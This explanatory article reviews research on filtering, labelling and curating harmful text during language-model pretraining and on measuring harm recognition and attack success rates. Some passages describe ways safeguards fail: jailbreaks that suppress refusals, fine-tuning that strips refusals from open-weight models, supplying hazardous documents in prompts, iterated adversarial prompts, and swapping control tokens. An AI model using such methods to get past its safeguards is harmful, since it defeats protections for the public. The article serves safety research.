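# Pretraining language models with harm labels and safety-curated text

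## How a language model learns about harm, and what is in dispute

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on a very large body of text, most of it from the web. The text includes insults, threats and instructions for fraud or violence. Developers can remove, label or rewrite this material for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, or they can leave it in and correct the model later. Researchers disagree about which choice gives the safest model. Most of their evidence comes from small models of 0.1 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), whereas GPT-3, a commercial model from 2020, had 175 billion.

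### Predicting the next token

Before training, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. For a document $x$ made of tokens $x_1$ to $x_n$, training pushes up the sum

$$\log \pi(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \pi(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1})$$

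where $\pi(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1})$ is the probability that the model gives to token $x_j$ after the tokens before it. Nothing in the sum depends on whether the document is true, kind or legal. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, describe the outcome as imitation of internet text, including the parts that people would object to if a model wrote them.

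To predict the next reply in a forum thread where two users are trading insults, a language model has to give insults a high probability. This also makes the model likely to write insults in that context, because it generates text by drawing tokens from the same probabilities. Insults are unlikely in a friendly thread about tomato seedlings, so the model's internal state has to differ between the two threads. Learning to predict text therefore trains a model both to produce abuse where abuse is likely and to distinguish abusive contexts from others.

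In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) collected sentence openings from the web and found that models could continue even harmless-looking ones with toxic text. Some of the openings that led to toxic text contained nothing worse than an opening quotation mark or a phrase like "full of". The researchers pointed to toxic material in the models' training corpora as the likely source.

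Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If the text is a question, the continuation may well be another question. Post-training is all the training after pretraining, and it turns the base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good answers. Preference training raises the probability of answers that people or other models rate highly, and refusal training adds harmful requests paired with polite refusals. These are all forms of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a much smaller and more selective dataset.

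Post-training changes which answers are likely, but it may not remove what the model learned earlier. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) base their case for earlier intervention on the slogan that alignment is not unlearning.

### Labellers and control tokens

Nobody can read a pretraining corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens, so every method that treats harmful text differently needs a labeller, which is a classifier or language model that scores text for harm. For example, Maini and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, to score a sample of web pages for safety from 0 (harmless) to 5, and cheaper models to score the rest.

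Labellers make mistakes, some of them systematic. Gehman and colleagues warn that toxicity detectors rely on individual words and overrate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority, so a sentence like "I'm a gay man" can score too high. A developer who removes or marks text based on such scores builds the bias into the training data.

Labellers also differ in what they count as harm. The classifier that Korbak and colleagues used detects toxicity, which roughly means comments rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. It would miss a politely written protocol for growing a dangerous pathogen, but it would flag a string of insults that contains no dangerous information. Studies in this field do not all target the same kind of harm, and a result about one kind may not apply to another.

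After a labeller scores the text, a developer can record the score in the training data with a control token, a special token that marks a property of the text around it. In conditional training, as Korbak and colleagues use it, a "good" or "bad" token goes before each sentence in the training data, depending on whether the sentence's score clears a threshold. The model learns what kind of text tends to follow each token. When the developer later puts the "good" token at the start of a generation, the model is more likely to produce the kind of text that followed "good" in training. The bad text stays in the corpus, so the model still learns from it, but learns it as text that follows the "bad" token.

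### Reading a concept from the activations

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, each layer outputs 4,096 numbers per token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes such a list, $h$, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds up the products and a constant to get a score, $w \cdot h + b$. Researchers fit the probe's weights on labelled examples without changing the language model, then test the probe on new examples. If the probe separates the classes well, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the concept linearly accessible.

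*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) gives a typical case. The probe has to separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?" (killing a process means stopping a running program).

Two numbers measure how well a probe does. Accuracy is the share of texts that it puts on the correct side of a cut-off. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe gives two harmful texts scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless texts 0.6 and 0.2. With a cut-off at 0.5, it gets two of the four right, so its accuracy is 50%. But the harmful text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless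 text, so the AUC is 0.75. The probe ranks the texts fairly well, but its cut-off is badly placed. Accuracy can also overstate how well a probe does. If 95 of 100 texts are harmless, a probe that gives every text the same low score, and so labels them all harmless, is 95% accurate but has an AUC of 0.5.

A good score can be weaker evidence than it seems, because harmful and harmless texts usually differ in vocabulary and the probe may be detecting alarming words instead of harm. Tsatsos checks for this by training a second classifier on the words of the prompt alone and measuring how much the probe adds. Barez and colleagues describe another check, in which researchers give the texts random labels and train the probe again. If it scores nearly as well on random labels, the original score is little evidence that the model represents the concept. They also stress that, even when a probe passes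 such checks, the activations may contain information that the model's later computation never uses.

Steering is one way to test whether a model uses information in its activations. A researcher averages the activations over texts of the desired kind, subtracts the average over texts of the undesired kind, and gets a direction $v$. While the model generates text, the researcher replaces the activations $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. For instance, adding a direction that runs from rude replies to polite ones should make the model answer a provocation more politely. If the behaviour changes consistently, something along that direction influences it, though adding $v$ may also disturb other things in the model.

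### Measuring behaviour

The usual measure of a model's behaviour is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests to which it gives a harmful answer. A lower ASR is safer, but the figure depends on what counts as a harmful answer. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) uses two scores. One checks for stock phrases of refusal such as "I'm sorry", and the other uses a separate model to judge whether the answer is safe. The two scores can differ because a reply may open with an apology and then comply, or may be too garbled to either refuse or cause harm.

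Base models need a different test from assistants because they have not learned to respond to requests. Maini and colleagues rewrite harmful requests as the beginnings of harmful texts and check whether the model completes them. The attack success rates for base models and assistants therefore come from different prompts, so a lower rate for the assistant is not a clean measure of what post-training achieved.

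A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero but is useless. Studies therefore also measure over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

A low attack success rate (ASR) at release may also not last. Benign fine-tuning, which is further training on harmless data, can unintentionally weaken refusals. For example, a company might train an assistant on school mathematics to make a tutor. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, therefore test each model as a base model, after instruction tuning, and after one pass through a set of school mathematics problems.

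### Knowledge, recognition and disposition

People discussing "what a model knows about harm" often conflate knowledge, recognition and disposition, which can vary independently. Knowledge here means having facts that someone could misuse, such as how a virus becomes more transmissible. Recognition means having internal states that differ between harmful and harmless text. Disposition is the tendency to produce or withhold harmful text. Researchers test knowledge with exam questions, recognition with probes, and disposition with attack success rate (ASR).

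A model can recognise that a question about nerve agents is dangerous without having learned any of the relevant chemistry. It can also have learned the chemistry, recognise the danger and answer anyway. Missing knowledge can itself cause harm. A model that has learned nothing about household chemicals might recommend mixing bleach with ammonia, while one that has learned that the mixture gives off toxic gas could warn the user.

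A model can also draw on knowledge outside its parameters. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on data without certain hazardous biology and found that the models could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. How a model responds when a user gives it a dangerous document depends on its disposition.

It is hard to tell from a model's behavior whether it recognizes harm or is only disposed to refuse, because a refusal looks like proof of both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found one direction in the activations for harmfulness and another for refusal. To tell them apart, they took a harmless request, added a question about whether the request could cause harm, and steered the model along each direction. Steering along the harmfulness direction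 changed the answer from no to yes, while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at no, even though the same steering makes a model refuse ordinary requests. They also found that some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals, weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely in place, so the model complies even though it registers the harm.

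So a model that recognises harm better will not necessarily behave better. It is reasonable to hope that better recognition gives post-training or steering a cleaner representation of harm to work with, but any claim that this improves behaviour needs its own evidence.

### The two claims

One claim about recognition is that labelling and curating text during pretraining makes harm easier to detect with a linear probe on the model's activations. To test this, researchers pretrain two models of the same design on the same amount of text, one on ordinary web text and one on the curated version. They then train the same kind of probe on each model's activations for the same passages. If the claim is right, the probe should have higher accuracy or AUC on the model with curated pretraining. Sam and colleagues run this kind of test on final-layer activations, using web passages that a labeller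 has marked safe or unsafe.

Giving both models the same passages removes part of the vocabulary problem, because both probes can use the same alarming words. But in the study by Sam and colleagues, the probe's labels come from the same safety-scoring scheme that guided the changes to the pretraining data. A better probe score could therefore partly reflect that the model has learned the scheme's scoring patterns, including its errors.

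The other claim, about the model's disposition, is that the same safety labels lead to a lower attack success rate (ASR) when a model is trained on them throughout pretraining than when it is trained on them only in fine-tuning, and that the ASR stays lower after benign fine-tuning. Korbak and colleagues made an early version of this argument, proposing to train desirable behaviour in from the start rather than let a model learn undesirable behaviour and then try to undo it. Testing the claim requires two models that differ only in when they are trained on the labels, with ASR measured before and after the same further training. The models also need similar over-refusal rates and general ability, since otherwise the lower ASR may only reflect a less useful model.

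Pretraining is so much longer than fine-tuning that a model given harm labels from the start usually sees far more of them. Korbak and colleagues pretrained with labels on 3.32 billion tokens and compared the result with fine-tuning on 1.6 billion and on 330 million. An advantage for pretraining in such a design could come from the earlier timing or from the extra labelled text.

### Four views on harmful text

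O'Brien and colleagues argue for removing text about hazardous biology, because an attacker will struggle to extract knowledge that a model never acquired. Korbak and colleagues would keep harmful text but label it, so that the model learns from all of it while generating only in the style of the good part. Maini and colleagues favour rewriting harmful passages to keep the facts and explain the danger, and replacing the worst material with written refusals. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for leaving toxic text in, and even adding some, on the theory that a model with a sharper internal concept of toxicity is easier to correct afterwards.

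## Removing harmful text before training

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, and an attacker can extract it with a single prompt that gets past the refusal. If the developer removes the relevant text before pretraining, a successful jailbreak should produce nothing useful, because the model never learned the answer. Stephen Casper, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, said in a University of Oxford announcement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities".

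The argument matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Developers cannot recall these models or monitor their use, and an attacker can fine-tune the refusals away. Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after pretraining, has not solved this. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer consistently undo the existing safeguards. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) raise a similar objection to conditional training, which still teaches the model harmful material that a jailbreak may bring out.

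### Blocklists, classifiers and thresholds

The simplest filter is a blocklist, which removes any text that contains a listed word. C4, a widely used corpus of web pages, excludes every page with a word from a public list of obscenities. Blocklists take very little compute, but they match words regardless of context, so they remove sex education along with pornography.

A classifier takes more of the text into account than a search for key terms, but it requires more computation. O'Brien and colleagues combined the two methods. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology with possible weapons uses. About 92% of the pretraining corpus contained too few of these terms to need further review. A small classifier can then judge the rest and keep harmless text that mentions pathogens, such as advice to cover your cough. The whole pipeline used less than 1% as much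 computation as training.

A classifier gives each document a score, and the developer removes everything above a threshold. Two quantities describe the result:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of harmful documents removed, $FN$ the number of harmful documents missed, and $FP$ the number of harmless documents removed. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Suppose that 1,000 documents in a million are harmful, and that a filter removes 95% of them along with 1% of the harmless ones. It removes 950 harmful documents and 9,990 harmless ones, so its precision is below 9%, and it misses 50 harmful documents. Most of the harmless documents removed resemble the harmful ones, such as texts on ordinary microbiology. Researchers often combine precision and recall into their harmonic mean, F1, which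 is 1 for a perfect classifier.

### Filtering out weapons knowledge

Chen and colleagues set out to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They first compared labellers on documents that a language model had written in answer to harmless and dangerous science questions. The best labeller was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large commercial model, with a prompt describing what to flag. It reached an F1 of 0.96 but cost too much to run on a whole corpus. A much smaller fine-tuned model reached 0.94.

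Chen and colleagues then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on the same number of unfiltered documents. Adding the prompted Sonnet classifier as a second step made the filter worse, and the model's weapons knowledge rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic test documents. If so, a classifier's test score is a poor predictor of how well it will filter.

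With the small classifier alone, accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the accuracy above chance:

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

At the same threshold, the study found no significant drop in performance on prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or ordinary science. The safety gain was small, because the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above guessing and the filtered one kept two thirds of that margin. The study did not test whether fine-tuning would restore what the filter had removed.

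*Deep Ignorance* tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens. The stricter of its two filters used only a blocklist and removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The weaker one added a classifier for the last 50 billion tokens, which let some of the flagged text back in. The filtered models scored at about chance on a version of the WMDP biology questions that does not show the model a list of options, with no apparent loss of general ability.

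To simulate an attack, O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed well below the unfiltered model's. For comparison, the researchers also tested Circuit Breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when the forbidden topic comes up. Before any tampering, it did slightly better than filtering on ordinary multiple-choice questions. But further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid its effect, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

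O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run many thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. An attacker can also avoid training by putting the information in the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. Adding Circuit Breaking to a filtered model blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together.

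Kyle O'Brien, the paper's co-lead author, now thinks it was too optimistic. The paper had argued that someone who already has the dangerous documents gains little from a model that reads them. O'Brien (2026) calls this a mistake of the chatbot era. Current AI agents greatly help even people who know the subject, so an attacker with the documents might gain a lot from an agent that can use them.

A commenter on O'Brien's posts raised the separate problem that a capable model might work out the missing knowledge from general physics and chemistry. Reliably preventing that would require removing the general knowledge or the reasoning ability too. Experiments on 6.9-billion-parameter models provide little evidence about this, because models of that size reason poorly.

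### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A long, harmless document may contain two dangerous sentences. A document filter has to either lose the rest of the document or let the sentences through. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, avoid this by labelling individual tokens. In the version they call loss masking, the model still reads a flagged token but gets no training signal for predicting it. If $m_j$ is 0 for flagged tokens and 1 for all others, training pushes up

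$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} m_j \log \pi(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1})$$

In the stricter version, removal, a placeholder also takes the flagged token's place, so that the model never reads it.

Small models cannot learn enough about weapons for a useful test, so Rathi and Radford instead tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. They labelled individual tokens in a sample of text using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's activations into many narrow features, some of which respond to medical text. They then trained a small classifier on these labels to label the rest.

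They then trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how well each predicted medical text. The largest model with token removal did no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both gaps grew with model size. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance, and one model's reply to a user described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Performance fell slightly in biology but not in other subjects.

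The factor of 7,000 measures how much medicine the model failed to learn, not how much effort an attacker would need to restore the knowledge. Rathi and Radford tested that separately by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered one. The model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as a model that had gone through RMU, a leading unlearning method. The model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many as the RMU model.

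### What toxicity filters cost

Researchers who filtered for toxicity found a less favourable trade-off. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 made without its obscenity blocklist. They scored each document with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit built from online comments, and removed those that scored above a threshold. For one model, they used an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

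| Documents removed | Share of corpus kept | Change in average question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Toxicity below 0.06 (inverse) | 92% | +1.7% |

The most heavily filtered models wrote the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at identifying it, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples. Models trained with the inverse filter were the best at identifying toxic text on every dataset. In another corpus, the Pile, books were the most profane part, and leaving them out reduced toxic generation by 6.2% and toxicity identification by 1.3%.

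Longpre and colleagues caution that the losses in question answering may come from having less text. That probably doesn't fully explain them, because filtering out low-quality writing left only 73% of C4 and still raised the average score by 1.2%.

Toxicity filters also inherit their classifiers' bias against text that mentions minorities. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl and colleagues therefore argued for checking whether a detoxified model can still handle text by and about marginalised groups. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu and colleagues found that detoxified models wrote worse continuations of African American English and that the methods made them less likely to mention minority identities. Some of those methods act while the model generates text, but they have the same weakness because they also treat dialect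 and identity terms as signs of toxicity.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, later ran seven filters on samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and counted the named people in the text that each one deleted. The two blocklists and three toxicity classifiers generally removed a larger share of the mentions of women than of men. One list of sexual terms removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Some of this difference reflects what the filters target, since the occupation they removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor.

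The harm filters also flagged different sentences as harmful. Another common classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the toxicity classifier behind the Dolma corpus flagged. The remaining two filters selected for writing quality and were no substitute for harm filters. The one that favoured text resembling Wikipedia kept more than 90% of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged.

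In a follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) examined four pretraining filters and three guardrails (models that screen an assistant's inputs and outputs). One filter, a list of sexual terms, flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Both rates are high because the sample included only sentences that at least one filter had flagged. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged sentences mentioning cisgender people slightly more often, because it contains few words about transgender people.

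Two students annotated 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. The sentences were chosen to include many on which the systems disagreed, so this figure is not an error rate for a whole corpus. The filters also let through much of the text that the guardrails flagged, including private information and text about weapons, which none of the four filters targets.

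### Facts and the recognition of harm

Weapons filters remove precise facts that appear in few documents, such as the steps for growing a pathogen, and a model that has not seen these facts cannot easily guess them. Toxicity filters remove abusive text, but the words used in insults also appear throughout ordinary text. A model that has read little abuse can therefore still write an insult, though it has seen fewer examples of what makes a passage abusive. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that a model may need exposure to harmful text to learn to avoid toxicity or refuse harmful requests, but does not need it to stay ignorant of a technical subject. This would also explain why the attack success rate (ASR) rose when Maini and colleagues trained only on the safest text.

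Rathi and Radford tested part of this explanation. They trained linear probes to tell medical tokens from others, and the probes did almost as well on filtered models as on unfiltered ones. The probes did much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. They conclude that a filtered model mainly separates familiar from unfamiliar text. This is enough to recognise a whole subject missing from its training data, but not to make distinctions within that subject. A filtered model can't recognise toxic text this way, because the words are familiar.

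They also trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones. So some ways of filtering out facts can also make refusals harder to teach.

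### What developers do now

Rathi and Radford write that most leading AI companies use basic data filtering as part of their safety work, but few explain it in detail. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers published their filters early on but later mostly gave generic descriptions. The report on Google's Gemma models mentions only heuristics and classifiers that remove "harmful or low-quality content". Meta's Llama 3 team detected toxic text but did not remove it, and used the results later in development. The survey found no mention of filtering for harm in the reports on DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2.

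In 2026, the developer Reflection released Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The abstract of its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the 23.8 trillion pretraining tokens only as diverse, curated and high-quality. The abstract's safety figures measure the model's behaviour, with Beam refusing or redirecting 88.9% of harmful requests and complying with 81.5% of harmless ones.

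*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026), a Reuters article, reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot removed data related to hacking from the training corpus and reinforcement learning tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept general coding material. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, it scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, but still outperformed its predecessor.

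That effect is much weaker than the one *Deep Ignorance* found for biology, probably in part because hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. O'Brien also finds the result weak and worries that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work only temporarily, and wants developers of open-weight models to invest now in methods that stop a model from reasoning about dangerous material even when a user supplies it.

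## Labelling text as good or bad and keeping all of it

In conditional training, the developer keeps the text that a filter would delete and puts a label in front of it. Korbak and colleagues argue for this approach. They say that good training text is already scarce, so filtering makes a model less capable, and that a less varied corpus can also make the model less robust and more biased.

### From source codes to harm labels

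The method grew out of work on controlling style. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model at the software company Salesforce on 140 gigabytes of text, with a control code at the start of each sequence. The codes came free with the data. Most named a source, such as Wikipedia or a particular Reddit forum, and some gave a web address or a review's star rating. If $c$ is the code, the model learns the probability of a text given its code:

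$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} p(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1}, c)$$

If the prompt is the code for horror stories followed by "A knife", the model writes a frightening scene. If the code is for product reviews, it praises a kitchen tool, and if the rating is one star, it writes complaints.

Bayes' rule also makes it possible to use the model to find the most likely code for a given text. For the sentence "Global warming is a lie.", it ranks the codes for forums on unpopular opinions and conspiracy theories first. A model trained to write from labels can therefore also serve as a classifier, which matters for the claim that labels improve recognition. But these codes record only where a text came from, and Keskar and colleagues stress that the model cannot distinguish right associations in its data from wrong ones.

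Gehman and colleagues tested control tokens that mark toxicity a year later and found them among the less effective ways to detoxify a model. Korbak and colleagues got substantially better results by putting a token in front of each sentence instead of one in front of the whole document.

### The method step by step

A program splits each document into sentences, and a labeller scores each one. For toxicity, Korbak and colleagues used Detoxify, a small classifier trained on online comments that people had rated. Each sentence then gets its "good" or "bad" token, except for a random 1%. Leaving those sentences without a token slightly improved the model's predictions of ordinary, unlabelled text.

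Training then proceeds as usual on the text with its tokens. For a document with sentences $x^1$ to $x^m$ and control tokens $c^1$ to $c^m$, it pushes up

$$\log \pi(c^1, x^1, \dots, c^m, x^m) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big[ \log \pi(c^i \mid \text{earlier text}) + \log \pi(x^i \mid c^i, \text{earlier text}) \Big]$$

The model learns from the first term in the brackets to predict, given the text so far, whether the next sentence will be good or bad. It learns from the second term what good and bad sentences look like.

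Because the model also learns to predict the "good" and "bad" tokens, it could write "bad" in the middle of a text and continue in that style. To prevent this, the researchers start each generated text with "good" and then set the probability of both tokens to zero. For code, they block only "bad", let the model write "good" before each line, and delete the "good" tokens afterwards.

Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, a doctoral thesis, describes the distribution that the model approximates after the "good" token:

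$$p(x \mid \text{good}) \propto p(x)\, p(\text{good} \mid x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of a text in the training corpus and $p(\text{good} \mid x)$ is the probability that the labeller approves it. With a fixed threshold, the second factor is either 1 or 0, so the target is the original corpus with the bad sentences removed and everything else in its original proportions. Korbak considers this closeness to human writing a safety advantage. Nobody can be sure that a reward function captures what people want, and a model that simply maximises one may find unexpected ways to score well.

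Training a model only on sentences that pass a perfect filter would have the same target as training it to write good sentences after the "good" token. But a model trained on filtered text can't learn facts and grammar from the rejected sentences, as a conditionally trained model can. If labelling works better than filtering, the advantage must come from something the model learns from bad text and can still use after the "good" token.

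The labeller's mistakes limit what either method can achieve, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 5% of the sentences in a corpus are toxic, and that the labeller catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones. Out of 10,000 sentences, 500 are toxic and 9,500 are clean. The labeller marks 50 toxic sentences and 9,310 clean ones as good, so the toxic share of the good text is

$$\frac{50}{50 + 9{,}310} \approx 0.53\%$$

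A model that perfectly imitated the sentences labelled good would write toxic sentences about one-ninth as often as they appear in the corpus. More training on the same labels would not lower that rate.

A stricter threshold would let less toxic text be labelled good. If the labeller caught 99% of the toxic sentences but also flagged half of the clean ones, only 0.1% of the text labelled good would be toxic. The "bad" token would then carry little information, since over 90% of the sentences it marked would be clean. Korbak and colleagues used an even stricter threshold in their experiments and marked only about the safest 5% of sentences as good.

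### Five ways to use the same scores

Korbak and colleagues pretrained models for three tasks. Each model had 124 million parameters and was trained on 3.32 billion tokens, about the best amount of text for that size. In the first task, the model should avoid toxic text. In the second, it should avoid personal information such as names, email addresses and phone numbers, which a detector counts in each sentence. In the third, which is unrelated to harm, it should write Python code that follows the language's official style guide, and a standard tool checks each line of the code.

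For each task, the study compared ordinary pretraining with conditional training and four other methods that use the same scores. One of the four was filtering, which removed whole documents with a poor average score and kept about the best quarter. The model trained on these documents about four times to reach the same number of training tokens.

Unlikelihood training keeps every sentence but trains the model away from the bad ones. For each token in a bad sentence, it pushes up

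$$\alpha \log \big(1 - \pi(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1})\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. This lowers the probability of the token that actually came next. It applies to every word in a bad sentence, including words like "the" and "you" that good sentences also need.

Reward-weighted regression trains on all sentences but gives more weight to those with better scores. It multiplies the usual training term for a sentence by $\exp(R/\beta)$, where $R$ is the sentence's score and $\beta$ controls how much the score matters. For toxicity, $R$ runs from −1 for the most toxic text to 0 for the cleanest, and the researchers set $\beta$ to 1. The most toxic sentence therefore gets $e^{-1}$, or about 37%, of the weight of a clean one, so the model still learns to imitate it. Advantage-weighted regression, a variant, first subtracts from $R$ the score the model predicts at that point in the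 text, so the weight depends on how much better or worse the sentence scores than predicted.

### Results without a prompt

To measure behaviour, the researchers sampled 4,096 short texts from each model without a prompt and averaged the labeller's scores. To measure general ability, they took 4,096 texts written by GPT-3 and calculated how much less probable each small model found them than GPT-3 did:

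$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{p_{\text{GPT-3}}(x_i)}{\pi(x_i)}$$

This measure estimates divergence from GPT-3, and a lower value suggests a more capable model. It favours ordinary pretraining because GPT-3 was trained that way.

Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score assigned by the classifier from 0.0141 to 0.0011, about thirteenfold. This average does not directly give the share of toxic texts. The score was still falling at the end of training for both conditional training and filtering, which suggests that more data would lower it further.

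On toxicity, conditional training stayed closer to GPT-3 than any other method that used the scores, and none of the others reached a lower toxicity score. On personal information and Python style, none beat it on both behaviour and closeness to GPT-3. Filtering ranked first or second for behaviour on every task and beat conditional training on Python style, but it moved the model furthest from GPT-3 on personal information and Python style. Unlikelihood training worked well against toxicity and barely helped on the other tasks. The two reward-weighted methods improved behaviour only slightly, which is unsurprising given how much weight they leave on bad text.

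The researchers also fine-tuned the toxicity and personal-information models on eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark, such as judging whether one sentence implies another. These tasks test what the models learned from the pretraining text without requiring them to generate any.

| Pretraining method | Average GLUE score, toxicity models | Average GLUE score, personal-information models |
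|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |

A network of the same design with no pretraining scored 53.4, so reward weighting on toxicity removed most of the benefit of pretraining. Conditional training stayed close to the ordinary model, but in the toxicity experiment it beat filtering by only 0.4 points, which is within the variation between repeated runs. The filtered model was trained without three quarters of the documents, so the GLUE results show little sign that training on the bad text helped. GLUE does not test whether a model can recognise toxic text, where an advantage would be more likely.

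Conditional training did slightly better than ordinary pretraining on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. It did worse at solving Python problems within 100 attempts, where only filtering matched ordinary pretraining and conditional training did no better than the reward-weighted methods. The conditionally trained models also used a somewhat less varied vocabulary.

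### Results with adversarial prompts

A model that behaves well without a prompt may still respond badly to a hostile one. Korbak and colleagues had InstructGPT, an early assistant from OpenAI, write prompts to draw out bad text. They scored each prompt by the average score of 512 completions, showed InstructGPT some of the most effective prompts as examples, and asked for more. They repeated this for ten rounds and ran the whole procedure ten times for each model.

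Conditional training and filtering were the most robust methods overall. On toxicity and personal information, the conditionally trained model's average score after ten rounds was as low as a tenth of the ordinary model's. Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust method on toxicity but the least robust on personal information. The most effective toxicity prompts were mostly strings of abuse. Completions of these prompts scored an average of 0.96 for the ordinary model, 0.16 for the conditionally trained model and 0.008 for the unlikelihood model.

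Scores for all the methods kept rising from round to round, with no clear plateau after the tenth. The researchers conclude that pretraining with labels makes a model more robust but not safe against an attacker who keeps trying. An average over many prompts can also hide the worst ones. On personal information, the most effective prompt was a list of email addresses, which scored 0.058 against the conditionally trained model. The best prompt against the ordinary model scored 0.036.

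The attacker also could not change the control tokens. A "good" token preceded every adversarial prompt, and the model could not generate "bad". The results therefore apply to a model behind an interface that adds the token. Someone who downloads the model can leave out "good" or replace it with "bad".

### Labels in ordinary words

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023) tested a similar idea in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, with models of up to 8.3 billion parameters. They wrote the label in ordinary words instead of special tokens. Their MEDA method puts a rounded toxicity score in front of a passage, such as "toxicity: 0.1", while INST uses a phrase such as "This is a non-toxic post."

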